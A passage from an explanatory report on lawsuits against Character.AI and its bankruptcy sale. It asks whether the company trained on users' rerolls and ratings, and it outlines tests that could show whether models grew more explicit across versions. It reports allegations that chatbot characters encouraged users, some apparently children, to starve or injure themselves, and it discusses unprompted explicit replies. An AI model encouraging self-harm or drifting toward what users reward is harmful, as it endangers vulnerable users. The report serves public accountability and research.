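Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai and its founders. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a newly unredacted version of the complaint includes chats from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which characters encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. These allegations concern extreme content, but not specifically sexual content.

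Character.AI says it forbids sexually explicit material, and it has ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky complaint in a test, and notes that the company has added other safety measures since the chats in that complaint. Colin Adams, now the chief executive, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that users' safety had remained a priority throughout the sale.

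*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several of the suits earlier in 2026, and Jones reports that the Garcia case was dismissed in October. Garcia's claims about how the product worked never went to trial. The News International reports that in early December the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

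### Whether the cases reveal training on rerolls

Nothing made public so far establishes that Character.AI trained on rerolls or ratings, though the court filings may contain more than press accounts have covered. Kentucky alleges that the company used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, but the allegation does not cover which replies the children kept.

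Jones also cites the company's training documentation, which says that the company trains models on users' interactions. "Interactions" could include rerolls and ratings, or just the text of chats. Training on either could lead the models to reflect users' choices, but the documentation doesn't show that the models became more explicit as a result.

According to the states' filings in the bankruptcy case, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could show whether the data included rerolls, ratings or only finished chats.

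### The pattern that would point to training

Each possible cause should leave a different pattern in the model's replies.

| Cause | Where explicit replies would appear | How they would change between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Scenes that resemble the text | Present from the first version trained on it |
| Character descriptions | Characters written as flirtatious or possessive | Little change |
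| Misread context | Ambiguous messages and long chats | Rarer as models improve |
| Product design | Similar points in many chats, often before a request for payment | Change when the company adds or removes a feature |
| Training on users' choices | Scenes like those in which users kept explicit replies | More common after each round of training |

To look for the last pattern, a developer could collect opening messages from users who had never rerolled, written anything sexual or chosen a romantic character. It would give the same messages and character descriptions to successive versions of the model, with the filters off, and count the explicit replies. Any increase could not come from earlier messages in the conversation, because the test would use only openings, or from more suggestive characters, because the descriptions would stay the same.

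The test needs many messages because unprompted explicit replies may be rare. If their share rose from 2% to 3%, the developer would need roughly 3,800 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A rise would still not prove that users' choices caused it, since companies usually change several things between versions. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on the real labels and one on the same labels shuffled at random among the replies. If only the first copy became more explicit, users' choices would have to be the cause.

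The developer should also report results separately for users whose chats resemble those of seekers, because a rise among a few people may not show in an average.

Outside researchers could run a rougher version. Wei, Zhang and Tyson recorded cases in which an unsafe answer belonged to a different category from the question. Toxic content made up 7.7% of these cases on character platforms and 3.2% in general-purpose models. Researchers could use the same method to track unprompted explicit replies from one release to the next, by asking harmless questions and counting the sexual answers. But outsiders can't turn off the filters, so they couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the app was blocking different content.

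For Character.AI, the full test would require the old models. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the winning bidder for the app, is due to receive the company's AI models if the court approves the sale. State attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying the models would protect the children whose chats were used to train them, but it would also make the full test impossible.
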